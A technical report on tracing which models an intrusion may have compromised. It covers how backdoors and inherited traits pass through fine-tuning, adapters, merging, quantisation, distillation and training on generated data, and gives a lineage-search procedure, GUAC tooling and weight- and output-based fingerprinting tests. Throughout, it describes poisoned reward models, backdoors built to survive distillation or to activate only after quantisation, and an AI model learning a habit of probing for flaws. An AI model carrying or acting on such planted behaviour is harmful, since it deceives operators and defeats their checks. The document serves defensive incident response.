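Training against a compromised reward model can introduce a backdoor into a clean model. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Rando and Tramèr planted such a backdoor by poisoning the human preference data used to train the reward model. An investigator should therefore trace every model trained against a compromised reward model.

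### Adapters, merging and quantisation

These three operations leave much of a parent's weights in place, so one can work out a good deal from the arithmetic alone.

If the base weights are $W$ and an adapter's change to them is $\Delta$, the combined model uses $W + \Delta$. Anything an intruder planted in $W$ is still there. The adapter may stop it from affecting the model's output, but removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

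A compromised adapter can also damage a clean base model. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on 90 examples to make copies of a 7-billion-parameter model prefer owls. When asked to choose an animal, the adapted models mentioned owls in every answer, while the original mentioned them in none of 300. An investigator who finds a compromised adapter should therefore look for every model that loaded it.

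With merging, the danger depends on where the damage is. Suppose an engineer fine-tunes the same base model $W$ twice, producing changes $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$, and then averages the two models:

$$M = W + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_B$$

If the intruder tampered only with the first fine-tuning run, the merged model has half of the damaging change. The planted behaviour may weaken or disappear, but it need not weaken by half, because a model's behaviour does not change in proportion to its weights. If the intruder tampered with the shared base, merging does not dilute the damage, because the merged model still contains the full base, even if it combines ten descendants.

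Quantisation changes each weight only slightly. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the software rounds them to 16 evenly spaced values, no weight moves by more than about 0.07. Engineers choose the method so that the smaller model behaves like the original, so a copy that keeps nearly all of the original's skills will probably keep a strong backdoor too. A weak backdoor may or may not survive. An attacker can also prepare a model so that the planted behaviour appears only after rounding, so the operator cannot clear a quantised copy by testing the original.

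### Distillation

If no distillation input meets the attacker's condition, the teacher never shows the planted behaviour and the student has nothing obvious to copy. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) finds that conventional backdoors fail to pass to the student for this reason, but it also describes backdoors designed for distillation that pass even when every input is clean.

An operator can't tell from a provenance record which kind an intruder planted. The inputs may not be clean either, particularly if they were stored on the compromised cluster.

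Broader traits pass more easily than conventional backdoors. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. They gave teachers a preference for bears and removed text that mentioned bears or used related words. Control students learned from teachers that had trained on documents without animals. The preference passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, some from different families.

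A small distillation run is nearly as risky as a large one. A few hundred distinct passages, each used several times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000 passages. A small teacher can also affect a larger student. The 160-million-parameter model's preference transferred to every larger model in its family up to 2.8 billion parameters, but little transferred in the other direction.

### Training on a parent's generated data

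A compromised model that writes training examples can pass on damage that is visible in those examples. If complaint-writer v2, which supplied complaints to the invented run support-ft-0412, wrote a few hundred harmful examples, the run would in effect have trained on poisoned data. An engineer might find those examples by reading the dataset. Some traits, however, pass through data that appears unrelated to them.

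In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. Student models trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls. The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, also covers teachers with broadly misaligned behaviour. According to Nature Asia's summary, most of the traits were simple and the mechanism was still unclear.

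#### Does the student need the same base model?

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. If that were always true, an investigator could ignore many links between models with different bases.

Tang and colleagues have since found weaker transfer when the teacher and student don't share a base model. They trained students on filtered number sequences from teachers with various animal preferences, and compared these students with others trained on numbers from unmodified models. The first three rows below are for 160-million-parameter models from Pythia, a family of open research models. The other rows pair one of those models with a larger Pythia model or with a model from another family, OLMo.

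| Relation between teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

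These are shares of runs across many training settings, so they do not give the chance of transfer in a typical company's pipeline. Some of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after prolonged training that also made the student worse at predicting text. Still, in every row, transfer occurred more often than chance could explain. This route is more dangerous when the teacher and student share a base, but a descendant with a different base may still be compromised.

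It can also be hard to tell whether two models share a starting point. Tang and colleagues found that a set of Pythia models, published as having different random starting weights, did not use different random seeds, so they had to train new ones for the comparison. An investigator who trusted the labels would have underestimated the risk of transfer between those models.

The strength of subliminal learning also depends on the type of model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a large effect in Alibaba's Qwen, a smaller one in Google's Gemma and essentially none in Mistral's Ministral. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, the most common way of training adapters. But Tang and colleagues also observed it when they trained all of a small model's weights, so an operator can't clear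 a student just because it was trained without an adapter.

#### Later generations

A long chain of derivations does not reliably remove a trait. Vo and colleagues started three chains from their owl-preferring models. Each model wrote number sequences, a filter removed everything but digits and punctuation, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on what was left. Owls appeared in 55.6% of answers after one generation and 21.1% after ten.

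Those chains were favourable cases. The team chose two of them because the filter kept most of their first models' outputs. In a fourth chain, the first model wrote mostly words, so the filter left little training data and the preference did not pass on.

The tenth-generation models also showed that a test can miss an inherited trait. Without the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), the models mentioned owls in none of 180 answers. Their internal activity had still shifted in the same direction as that of the original owl-preferring models. When the researchers added a tenth-generation model's shift to the untouched original model, the original mentioned owls in 19% of answers, even without the system prompt.

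The student may also end up with a slightly different trait from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to show related traits, so a test for the teacher's exact behaviour could miss what the student learned.

All of these experiments used traits that affect a model's ordinary behaviour. A backdoor that stays inactive while the model writes data may leave a much weaker signal in that data, or none, and the distillation results suggest that many conventional backdoors would not pass this way. This is a reason to examine descendants trained on such data after the others, but not enough to clear them.

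### Accidental faults

An intrusion can also damage models by accident, as can faults unrelated to an intruder, such as a driver that miscalculates weight updates or a disk error that corrupts part of a dataset. Accidental damage isn't designed to escape detection or survive further training, so it may spread differently from a backdoor.

Suppose a numerical bug makes a model worse at arithmetic. A model fine-tuned from it starts with the damaged weights, but may recover if the new training includes plenty of correct arithmetic. A student distilled from the damaged model can copy its wrong answers if the inputs include arithmetic, but may learn none of them if the inputs are all about customer complaints. If the bug was instead in the quantisation software, the original model is unaffected, and the investigator needs to trace only the quantised copies and anything built from them.

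Further training does not always restore abilities that a model lost when it was backdoored. When Zhan and colleagues planted their backdoor in the 30-billion-parameter model, they unintentionally reduced the number of programming tasks it could solve from 101 to 20 out of 300. After clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the model solved only 14. The team did not report how an undamaged copy performed after the same training, so the clean training may have caused some of the loss.

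An accidental fault is easier to rule out if its symptom is known. If the symptom is poor arithmetic, for example, the operator can give every descendant the same arithmetic test and clear those whose results match an unaffected model's.

Other accidents change a model's general tendencies, and these are harder to rule out. OpenAI's Internal Model 1 learned a habit of probing for flaws, which is more like the misaligned behaviour that Cloud and colleagues transmitted through generated data than like an arithmetic error. An operator should therefore trace the habit through distillation and generated data as well as through weights.

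### Which links to follow

When the tampering may have been deliberate, an investigator should follow every type of link by default. Survival rates can help decide which descendants to examine first, but none of the evidence is strong enough to clear a descendant solely because of how it was derived. A model used only for comparison in a test is not a parent, so there is no link to follow.

| Derivation | Evidence that damage passes on | Strength of the evidence | Follow by default? |
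|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a tampered dataset | 250 documents planted a backdoor at every size up to 13 billion parameters; another backdoor still worked about 92% of the time after clean later training | Strong | Yes, however small the change |
| Fine-tuning | 7% to 20% attack success for ordinary backdoors in Zhan and colleagues, about 40% in *MetaBackdoor*, and over 90% in *Malice in Agentland* | Strong, but the rate is unpredictable | Yes |
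| Safety training or reinforcement learning | Little change in attack success in Zhan and colleagues; the 2024 experiments also failed to remove backdoors | Strong | Yes |
| Training against a compromised reward model | Poisoned preference data planted a backdoor in 2023 | Moderate | Yes |
| Separately stored adapter | The base weights stay intact; adapters alone gave models a preference for owls | Strong for a compromised adapter; inferred from the arithmetic for a compromised base | Yes, from the base and from the adapter |
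| Merging | Part of each source model's change remains, and all of a shared base | Inferred from the arithmetic | Yes, from every source model |
| Quantisation | The weights barely change | Inferred from the arithmetic | Yes |
| Distillation | Conventional backdoors fail to pass with clean inputs, but specially designed ones pass; a simple preference passed in 26 of 30 pairings | Moderate | Yes |
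| Training on outputs, same base model | 97% of students exceeded every control in one family; a preference lasted ten generations | Strong for simple traits, weak for backdoors | Yes |
| Training on outputs, different base model | 14% to 19% of students exceeded every control, mostly by small amounts | Weak | Yes, but examine these descendants last |

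## Working out which models may be affected

Once an operator has decided to follow every kind of derivation, they can find the affected models by searching the lineage graph. The investigator marks the directly exposed models, then everything made from them, and continues until there is nothing new to mark. The search depends on what Cesarano and Monperrus call traceability, the ability to list and verify all of an item's ancestors and descendants. A laptop can search a graph with a million links in seconds, but deciding where to start and how to handle vague or missing records takes much longer.

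### The procedure

The investigator begins by listing the compromised components, which may include more than the cluster. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that training and serving jobs often share a base container image, so one update to that image changes the environment of every job built on it. An intruder who tampered with such an image could have damaged training runs on clusters they never entered.

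Each component needs its own exposure window. For example, an operator might lock the intruder out of a cluster on 17 March but not cancel a stolen storage key until 2 April. The type of component then determines what counts as directly exposed.

| Compromised component | What to select |
|---|---|
| Cluster or machine | Every model, checkpoint and dataset that a job wrote there during the window, including merged and converted models |
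| Container image or package | The outputs of every job that loaded the tampered version, on any cluster and at any date |
| Dataset | The outputs of every run that read it after the tampering may have begun |
| Account or key | The outputs of every run that someone started with it, and every file it had permission to change |
| Storage | Every file it held during the window, unless the file passes a hash check |

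A job that used a tampered image may be affected no matter when it ran, because saved copies of the image can outlast the intrusion. If a record has no dates, the investigator should assume that the job ran during the intrusion.

If a file was only stored on a compromised component, or the intruder only had permission to change it, the investigator recomputes its hash and compares it with one recorded before the window in a place the intruder could not edit. The file is clear if the hashes match, and directly exposed if they differ or nobody recorded one.

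The rest is a loop that follows every link out of every suspect file:

```
suspect_from = {}    # file -> earliest time its contents may be damaged
queue = []

function mark(file, time):
    if file not in suspect_from or time < suspect_from[file]:
        suspect_from[file] = time
        add file to queue

for file in all_files:              # models, checkpoints and datasets
    if its job used a compromised component, during that
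       component's window, before writing the file:
        mark(file, file.written)
    else if the intruder could have changed the file during a window
       and it matches no hash recorded before that window:
        mark(file, window.start)

while queue is not empty:
    parent = next file in queue
    for link in links_from(parent):
        if link.last_read is unknown
           or link.last_read >= suspect_from[parent]:
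            mark(link.child, link.child.written)
```

The investigator runs it again whenever a window changes, a hash check fails or someone finds a missing link.

The recorded times prevent some false alarms. If an intruder may have overwritten a stored model on 3 March, a copy quantised from it in February is still safe, so the search skips that link. The times also make it possible to rule out a run's early checkpoints when its later ones are suspect.

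The graph should have one node for each hash, not one for each model name. Stokes and colleagues note that provenance normally forms a graph without loops, since nothing can be its own ancestor. If the graph contains a loop, two versions of a model probably share a name, or one of the dates is wrong. The search will still finish, but it may mark models unrelated to the intrusion.

A matching hash doesn't prove that a stored model was intact when a job loaded it. An intruder could replace the model on 5 March, let a job load the replacement, and put the original back on 6 March. The stored file would pass the check even though the job had trained from a tampered model. Every job should therefore record the hash of what it loaded. This matters most for jobs on clean machines that read from the compromised storage, because jobs on the compromised cluster are directly exposed anyway.

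### A worked example with 12 models

In this invented example, an intruder controlled cluster C from 3 to 17 March. The operator made the first four models in the table on C and ran all later work elsewhere. As soon as a job wrote a model or checkpoint, the operator recorded its hash outside C.

| Model | How the operator made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B0 | Finished training on 20 February and stayed on C's disks | Clear, if its hash still matches |
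| Q0 | Quantised from B0 on 22 February, then moved to separate storage the same day | Clear |
| B1 | Continued training from B0 from 25 February to 10 March, with daily checkpoints | Directly exposed |
| A1 | Adapter trained on B0 on 5 March | Directly exposed |
| F1 | Fine-tuned from B1's 1 March checkpoint | Clear |
| F2 | Fine-tuned from the final B1 | Affected through B1's weights |
| R2 | Reward model trained from the final B1 | Affected through B1's weights |
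| Q1 | Quantised from F2 | Affected through F2's weights |
| M1 | Merged from F1 and A1 | Affected through A1's weights |
| S1 | Distilled from F2 | Affected through F2's training signal |
| T1 | Trained on text that F2 wrote | Affected through F2's data |
| P1 | Tuned from F1, with R2 scoring its answers | Affected through R2's training signal |

The search starts from B1 and A1. B1 leads to F2 and R2, and A1 leads to M1. F2 then leads to Q1, S1 and T1, while R2 leads to P1. That makes nine affected models out of 12.

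F2 is linked to T1 through a dataset, which the search also marks. If another team trains on the same text next month, the next search will find that team's model too.

F1 is clear even though it comes from a run that the intruder later reached. Suppose the engineer who trained F1 copied the 1 March checkpoint from C on 6 March, when the intruder could have replaced the file. F1's record contains the hash of the file the job loaded, and that hash matches the one the operator recorded on 1 March. If either hash were missing, F1 would have to be treated as affected.

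If B0's hash no longer matches the recorded value, add B0 to the list, which brings the total to ten. Q0 stays off the list because the conversion job read B0 nine days before the intruder arrived. F1 also stays off because B1's run had loaded B0 by 25 February.

Some of the nine models may be undamaged. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the same problem in ordinary software, where a program can include a vulnerable library without ever running the vulnerable code, and it is hard to tell whether the program runs that code.

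### What happens when the records are worse

The same search gives different answers if the records leave something out.

| Records available | Models listed | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9 | None |
| Only links that pass on weights | 6 | Misses S1, T1 and P1 |
| Only links that pass on weights, and M1's record omits A1 | 5 | Misses S1, T1, P1 and M1 |
| Complete, except that F1's record gives its parent only as "B1" | 10 | Wrongly includes F1 |

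An operator who records only where each model's weights came from therefore misses a third of the affected models. P1 is the easiest to overlook because its weights come from F1, which is unaffected. P1 is affected through R2, which contributed no weights.

Merging software can cause the second omission by recording the main model and treating the adapter as a setting. M1 then appears to descend only from F1.

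The vague entry for F1 can instead put an unaffected model on the list. If the record gives only "B1" and does not identify the checkpoint, the investigator cannot tell whether F1 came from the 1 March checkpoint or the final model, so F1 has to be included. Including F1 unnecessarily is a much less serious mistake than missing P1. The operator may waste a few days examining F1, whereas a missed P1 stays in use and may become the base for another model.

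One error can also hide another. If the records contain only weight links and F1's parent is recorded vaguely, the search wrongly marks F1 and then its descendant P1. P1 does belong on the list, but because of R2. An investigator who later clears F1 would then clear P1 as well and miss that danger. The operator should therefore save every route by which a model could be affected, not only the first one the search finds.

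### How to treat unknown links

A model's parent may be unknown because somebody left a field blank, a label such as "latest" pointed to several checkpoints, or two records disagree. In SLSA provenance, an empty list of parents also counts as unknown.

When a model's parent is uncertain, a good approach is to add a link from every plausible parent, label those links "possible", and run the search twice. The first search follows only confirmed links and gives the smallest affected set that the records support. The second also follows the possible links and gives the largest. The operator should treat every model in the larger set as affected for now, and investigate those that appear only in that set.

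Suppose P1's record leaves the reward model blank, and the team had two reward models at the time, R2 and an older one with no link to C. The search finds eight affected models using only confirmed links. Including possible links adds a ninth, P1, so the investigator can go straight to checking which reward model it used.

An investigator can narrow the list of plausible parents by ruling out any model that did not yet exist when the child's run read its parent, or that the job's account had no permission to open. If the child inherited its parent's weights, the two models must usually have compatible shapes. A model with 7 billion parameters cannot be an ordinary fine-tune of one with 70 billion, although it could have been trained to imitate the larger model's outputs. Storage logs may show which candidate the job opened. Tests on the models can also suggest a parent, which the investigator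 can record as a possible link.

If none of this helps, every suspect model that the job could have read remains a plausible parent, so a model of completely unknown origin will usually end up in the larger set. Such a model probably has nothing to do with the intrusion, but excluding it would mean clearing it because of poor records.

Investigators should start with the unknown links that could add a model to the list, especially a model with many descendants. Some unknown links are not worth investigating. For example, if T1's record also had a blank for a second data source, filling it in would not change T1's status, because T1 is already affected through F2.

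Survival rates for damage vary too widely between experiments to justify giving each link a probability of passing it on, multiplying along each route, and ignoring models below some threshold. Multiplying would also treat errors in the records as independent, when one faulty script may have dropped the same field from hundreds of runs.

### Choosing the exposure window

To work out when the window starts, the investigator should look for the last time the operator can show that the component was clean, for instance when engineers rebuilt its machines from a trusted image, and for the earliest confirmed trace of the intruder. The intruder arrived between those two dates. The first alert is a poor choice for the start of the window because intruders are often present for some time before anyone notices.

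The operator also needs to know how far back the logs go. If the cluster keeps its logs for 30 days, the operator can't use them to rule out an earlier intrusion. The logs also can't rule out an intrusion during a period when logging was switched off or when the intruder could have edited them.

As with unknown links, the operator can run the search with both dates. In the worked example, suppose an investigator finds that the intruder logged in to C on 28 February, three days earlier than first thought. B1's 1 March checkpoint then falls inside the window. Its hash still matches, but the intruder may have been interfering with the job before the job wrote the file. The operator adds F1 to the list, which now has ten models.

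M1 and P1 were already on the list, but are now there for a second reason: both also descend from F1. M1 will remain affected even if the investigator clears A1.

The next table gives the result for each possible arrival date, counted from midnight, assuming that every file the operator wrote before the intruder arrived still matches its recorded hash.

| Intruder's arrival | Affected models | Clear models |
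|---|---|---|
| 20 February or shortly before | 12 | None |
| 21 or 22 February | 11 | B0 |
| 23 February to 1 March | 10 | B0, Q0 |
| 2 to 5 March | 9 | B0, Q0, F1 |
| 6 to 10 March | 7 | B0, Q0, F1, A1, M1 |
| 11 to 17 March | 0 | All 12 |

The affected set changes on only a few dates, so the investigator does not need to know exactly when the intruder arrived. For example, the set is the same whether they came on 24 or 27 February. If they were there by 20 February, however, B0 would be affected and so would everything else. An investigator with limited time should therefore look for evidence about 20 February before reconstructing the rest of the timeline.

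If that evidence no longer exists, the operator should use the earlier date. This can create a lot of work when the last known clean date is many months ago, and some operators will be unwilling to treat every model they have made since then as suspect. They can still start with the models that would be affected whichever plausible date is correct, and they should mark the others as unresolved rather than clear.

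The end of the window can be uncertain too. The window closes when the operator has removed the intruder's access, cancelled every stolen credential and replaced any software the intruder may have changed. A rebuild alone may not be enough, as OpenAI found with its package service. In the worked example, a later end date would add no runs, because no job used C after 10 March, but on a busy cluster each extra day could add dozens.

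Models outside the affected set can also provide evidence about the window. Suppose investigators find a backdoor in F2 and then find the same one in F1, which is supposed to be clear. Both models descend from B0 and the early part of B1's run, so either the intruder arrived before the 1 March checkpoint or a record is missing a link. A test of F1 that finds nothing is much less informative.

Widening a window or adding a link can add models to the affected set but never remove any, so the operator can act on an early result before the timeline is final. The operator should save each result with the windows, links and registry copy used to produce it. If the start date later changes, the operator can then see which models it had cleared based on the old date.

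### What GUAC adds

A small company may be able to run the search with a short script that reads one registry. A large company's records may be scattered among build systems, model registries, storage accounts and suppliers' documents. Google's *Announcing GUAC great pairing with SLSA* (2022) estimated that tracing everything connected to one faulty software component could involve thousands of documents from hundreds of sources.

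GUAC (Graph for Understanding Artifact Composition) is an open-source tool that gathers such documents into one database. The software-security company Kusari started it with Google and Purdue University. According to *GUAC 1.0 is Now Available* (Patel, Lum and Torres-Arias, 2025), it collects bills of materials from file systems, online storage, and repositories of code and container images, then turns them into a graph. It also adds information from outside services, such as known vulnerabilities and further dependencies.

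GUAC can also read SLSA provenance. Its data model stores the file a build produced, the files it was built from, the builder, and the start and finish times. The list of input files can have any length, so it can include both of M1's parents. Users can follow the links in either direction. They can also record that two hashes belong to identical files, which helps if one team used SHA-1 and another used SHA-256.

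GUAC handles disagreements between documents better than a simple table of parents would. It treats each link as a claim and keeps the document the claim came from, so it can hold two conflicting claims. If one document lists the 1 March checkpoint as F1's parent and another lists the final B1, an investigator can keep both claims and decide which to believe.

#### Marking and searching

GUAC's *Reacting to a supply chain incident* demonstrates a forward search on ordinary software. The user marks a package as bad, gives a reason, and asks for everything that depends on it. In the demonstration, a supposedly compromised time-zone data package turns up in container images for Kubernetes, Redis, Nginx and Python, all widely used.

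A user can mark a package, a source repository or an individual file this way, but not a builder. Before GUAC can trace the effects of a compromise of cluster C, an investigator therefore has to retrieve the builds that ran on C, select those that overlap the exposure window, and mark the resulting files as bad.

Another command produces a "patch plan", which arranges the dependents in levels. GUAC's *Query for a patch plan via CLI Demo* starts with a library for parsing text. The next level contains a Google library that uses it, and the level after that includes the Kubernetes API server and the Caddy web server. For the 12 models, the first level would be B1 and A1, the second F2, R2 and M1, and the third Q1, S1, T1 and P1.

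The command has a limit on how many levels it searches, and the user has to set that limit high enough. An investigator who searched only one level from B1 and A1 would find five of the nine affected models and see no sign that there were others.

The same demonstration reproduces the false alarm about F1. When the user asks about one version of a package, GUAC also returns things that depend on the package's name, because a fault in one version may implicate the name. This is sensible for an urgent software alert, but in a model registry it could flag every descendant of every version of B1 as affected. Operators can avoid this by identifying models by hash.

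The built-in search in GUAC (2024) also does not use the dates that the procedure needs. It takes a starting package, an optional stopping point and a maximum depth, so it cannot exclude Q0 on the grounds that someone quantised it before B0 could have been overwritten. An operator can add that test in a custom query. Patel and colleagues note that users can write their own queries for questions GUAC does not cover, and give the example of a short Python script that compares software licences. A script implementing the pseudocode above would not be much longer.

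#### How ready it is for models

Chaudhuri and colleagues recommended GUAC for AI records in 2024 and expected it to need only "minimal changes". In November 2024, Maruseac and Patel (2024) gave a talk on using it with SLSA to find the "blast radius of models affected" by an attack, but they promised only to lay the groundwork. In June 2025, Maruseac (2025) said that combining signatures, model cards, provenance and bills of materials would make it possible to find every model trained on a poisoned dataset. In July 2025, OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) still listed using GUAC to inspect model supply chains after an incident as a future plan.

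An operator should therefore test GUAC on a small graph with a known answer, such as the 12-model example, before relying on it in an emergency. A correct setup should return nine models for a window that starts on 3 March and ten for one that starts on 28 February. If it returns six, it is probably ignoring links that pass on data or a training signal.

GUAC can help an operator notice missing records, though it cannot find a link that isn't recorded in any document. GUAC's *What is Known and Unknown about your Software Supply Chain* describes a query that lists the evidence available for an item, including any SLSA attestation. Running this query on every model before an incident would show which models have no record of how they were made.

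## Inferring a model's origin when records are missing

An operator who checks every model for a provenance record will probably find some without one. If the operator still has a copy of the suspect parent model, they can test whether an undocumented model descends from it. Researchers call this fingerprinting or provenance testing.

Comparing two models' weights gives stronger evidence than comparing their outputs, but it requires both models' files. An investigator who can only send prompts to the unexplained model has to compare outputs. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) cites experiments in which methods that used the weights were much more reliable, because outputs are more random and less stable. Output tests matter mainly for models that somebody else runs, since an operator tracing its own models normally has the weights.

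### Comparing weights

Training starts from random weights, and traces of them remain even after a long run. Models that start from different random weights end up with weights that do not correspond, even if they share a design and a dataset. Fine-tuning usually changes the parent model's weights only a little.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a test on the order of a network's hidden units, the small calculating elements inside each layer. An engineer could shuffle the units in a layer, moving their connections with them, without changing any of the model's answers. In two unrelated models, unit 17 of one therefore has no special resemblance to unit 17 of the other. Fine-tuning leaves the units where they are, so a parent's unit 17 still resembles its child's. The test has five steps:

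1. In each layer, compare every unit of the first model with every unit of the second.
2. Pair the units off so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Measure how well the positions of the paired units agree.
4. Convert the result into a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this close if the models were unrelated.
5. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

The team ran the test on 21 public models with the same design as Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama. These models form 210 pairs, 69 of them related, and the test identified all 69. One of the related models had been trained on 750 billion tokens beyond its parent's training, more than a third of the number used to train the parent.

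The team also trained two models with the same design and data but different starting weights, and the test did not link them. This matters to an operator with dozens of separate runs of one recipe, since a compromise in one run does not show whether the others were compromised.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore made a second version that pairs the units twice, once with each of two sets of weights. Anyone shuffling the layer would probably have to shuffle both sets in the same way. If the two pairings agree, the models are related. This version does not give an exact p-value, but its scores behaved like p-values on the 141 unrelated pairs of models. It still linked a descendant to Llama 2 when the team retrained any one of 32 parts of the descendant from scratch.

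The second version also works on models of different sizes. It identified which layers Meta had reused from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in two smaller ones, so it could help an investigator find which parts of a merged or cut-down model came from a suspect one.

Other teams compare summaries of the weights. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) measures how widely certain weights vary within each layer, then compares models by how that spread changes from the first layer to the last. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, also use only the stored weights, because results from running a model can depend on the prompts and software. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AttnDiff*, instead run the model and track which words it draws on while processing 60 test items. Their similarity scores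 were above 0.98 for derived models and below 0.22 for unrelated families.

That is a wide gap, but Llama and Qwen are easier to tell apart than two of an operator's own runs. *FNF* (2026) adds that most methods focus on models of the same size and design, and overlook models that were enlarged with new layers and then trained further.

### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

In 2026 Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free tool for comparing models. Cisco sells AI security products, and the accuracy figures below are its own. The kit computes five signals from a model's weights. Three use embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model) or normalisation layers (small layers that rescale values between the larger ones).

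| Signal | What the kit compares | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | How close selected tokens' embeddings are to one another | The arrangement is particular to a training run and survives fine-tuning |
| Embedding norm distribution | The spread of the embeddings' sizes | It reflects how often words appeared in training |
| Norm layer fingerprint | The weights of the normalisation layers | Fine-tuning barely changes them |
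| Layer energy profile | The overall size of the weights in each layer | Separate runs give different profiles, even with the same design |
| Weight-value cosine | Weights in corresponding layers, directly | The result is close to zero for separately trained models |

The kit combines these signals into an identity score between 0 and 1, leaving out any it cannot compute. The score excludes the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, because unrelated models often share one.

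Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* gives a recall (the share of related pairs found) of 94.6% and a precision (the share of matches that are correct) of 98.1%. These figures imply three missed pairs and one false match. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four narrower layers, or rebuilding a model's vocabulary.

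With one false match in 56 pairs, the true error rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to nearly 10%. Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* may also do worse on new models. According to its documentation, Cisco used a 111-pair benchmark, apparently this one, to decide how much weight to give each signal.

According to its documentation, the kit first compares the two models' configuration files and, if the designs match closely enough, returns "Confirmed Match" regardless of their weights. If an operator trained ten models from scratch with one configuration, the kit could wrongly confirm all ten as relatives, so it is safer to use the identity score alone. The operator also needs to supply fingerprints of its own suspect models, because the built-in database covers only about 150 public base models.

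#### What Cisco counts as derivation

Cisco published a definition to go with the kit. Two models are related if one of the following connects them:

- someone trained one from a checkpoint of the other;
- someone distilled one from the other;
- someone made one from the other by a mechanical change, such as quantisation or merging;
- one is an exact copy of the other;
- any chain of these steps links them.

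A shared design, dataset, tokenizer or family name does not count. Llama 2's 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models are therefore unrelated under this definition.

The definition is too narrow for tracing a compromise. It excludes models whose only connection is that one trained on text the other generated, and none of its five conditions covers a reward model. Damage can pass through both the generated text and the reward model. Zhu and colleagues use an even narrower definition, under which a distilled model is independent of its teacher.

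Cisco also advises reviewers to call a pair of models unrelated when the evidence is ambiguous. It reasons that a false match can lead directly to a licensing accusation, whereas a manual review or an audit may catch a missed match. After an intrusion, missing a descendant of a compromised model is worse than recording a false match, so an operator should record an ambiguous result as a possible link.

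#### The Nemotron and Qwen study

*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether a model's origins remain detectable after another company retrains and renames it. The team came from Cisco and VAIL, a company with its own fingerprinting method. They studied NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built on Alibaba's Qwen, some on Llama and some on its own base models. For each Nemotron model, they found the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many were Qwen, once using the kit's identity score and once using VAIL's method, which compares how models respond to fixed inputs.

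| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of the 15 nearest by weights | Qwen share of the 100 nearest by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen's share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order, which is good evidence that traces of a base model survive, but much weaker evidence about any single model's origin. At least one Nemotron model built on Qwen had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest by behaviour, while one built on NVIDIA's own base had 38.

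NVIDIA's own models resembled Qwen in behaviour but not in weights. One possible reason is that NVIDIA trained some of them on data generated by Qwen models, though the study could not rule out other explanations.

### Comparing outputs

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs only the ability to send prompts. The investigator gives the suspected parent $f$ and the unexplained model $g$ the same $T$ unfinished sentences, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and records the next token from each. The statistic is the share of prompts on which the two agree:

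$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_j) = g(x_j)\right]$$

Here $x_j$ is the $j$-th prompt, and the bracket counts as 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they differ.

No fixed value of $\mu$ proves descent, because all competent models agree fairly often. The investigator therefore also measures how often $g$ agrees with each of $m$ control models, which are known not to be its ancestors but have abilities similar to those of $f$. These agreement rates, $\mu_1, \ldots, \mu_m$, are the baseline. For each control, a z-test, which compares two proportions, gives the p-value for the hypothesis that $\mu$ is no higher than $\mu_i$.

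Suppose $g$ agrees with the suspected parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest of ten controls on 560. Then

$$z = \frac{0.62 - 0.56}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.59 \times 0.41 / 1000}} \approx 2.7$$

where 0.59 is the average of the two proportions. The p-value is about 0.003.

Making ten comparisons increases the risk of a misleading result by chance, so the test applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. The correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and requires the $k$-th to be no more than $0.05/(m-k+1)$. With ten controls ($m = 10$), the limits rise from 0.005 for the smallest p-value to 0.05 for the largest. The test reports a match only if all ten pass. In this example they all pass, because the closest control has the largest p-value and it is below 0.005. If the closest control had agreed on 600 prompts, its p-value would have been about 0.18 and the test would not have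 reported a match.

If there are several possible parents, the test picks whichever model agrees with $g$ most often. If that model is a control, the test finds no match. Otherwise, the test compares it with all the other candidates and controls.

#### How well the test works

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 public models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, precision was 90% to 95% and recall 80% to 90%. The true parent had the highest agreement in 93% of cases in one collection of models and 89% in the other.

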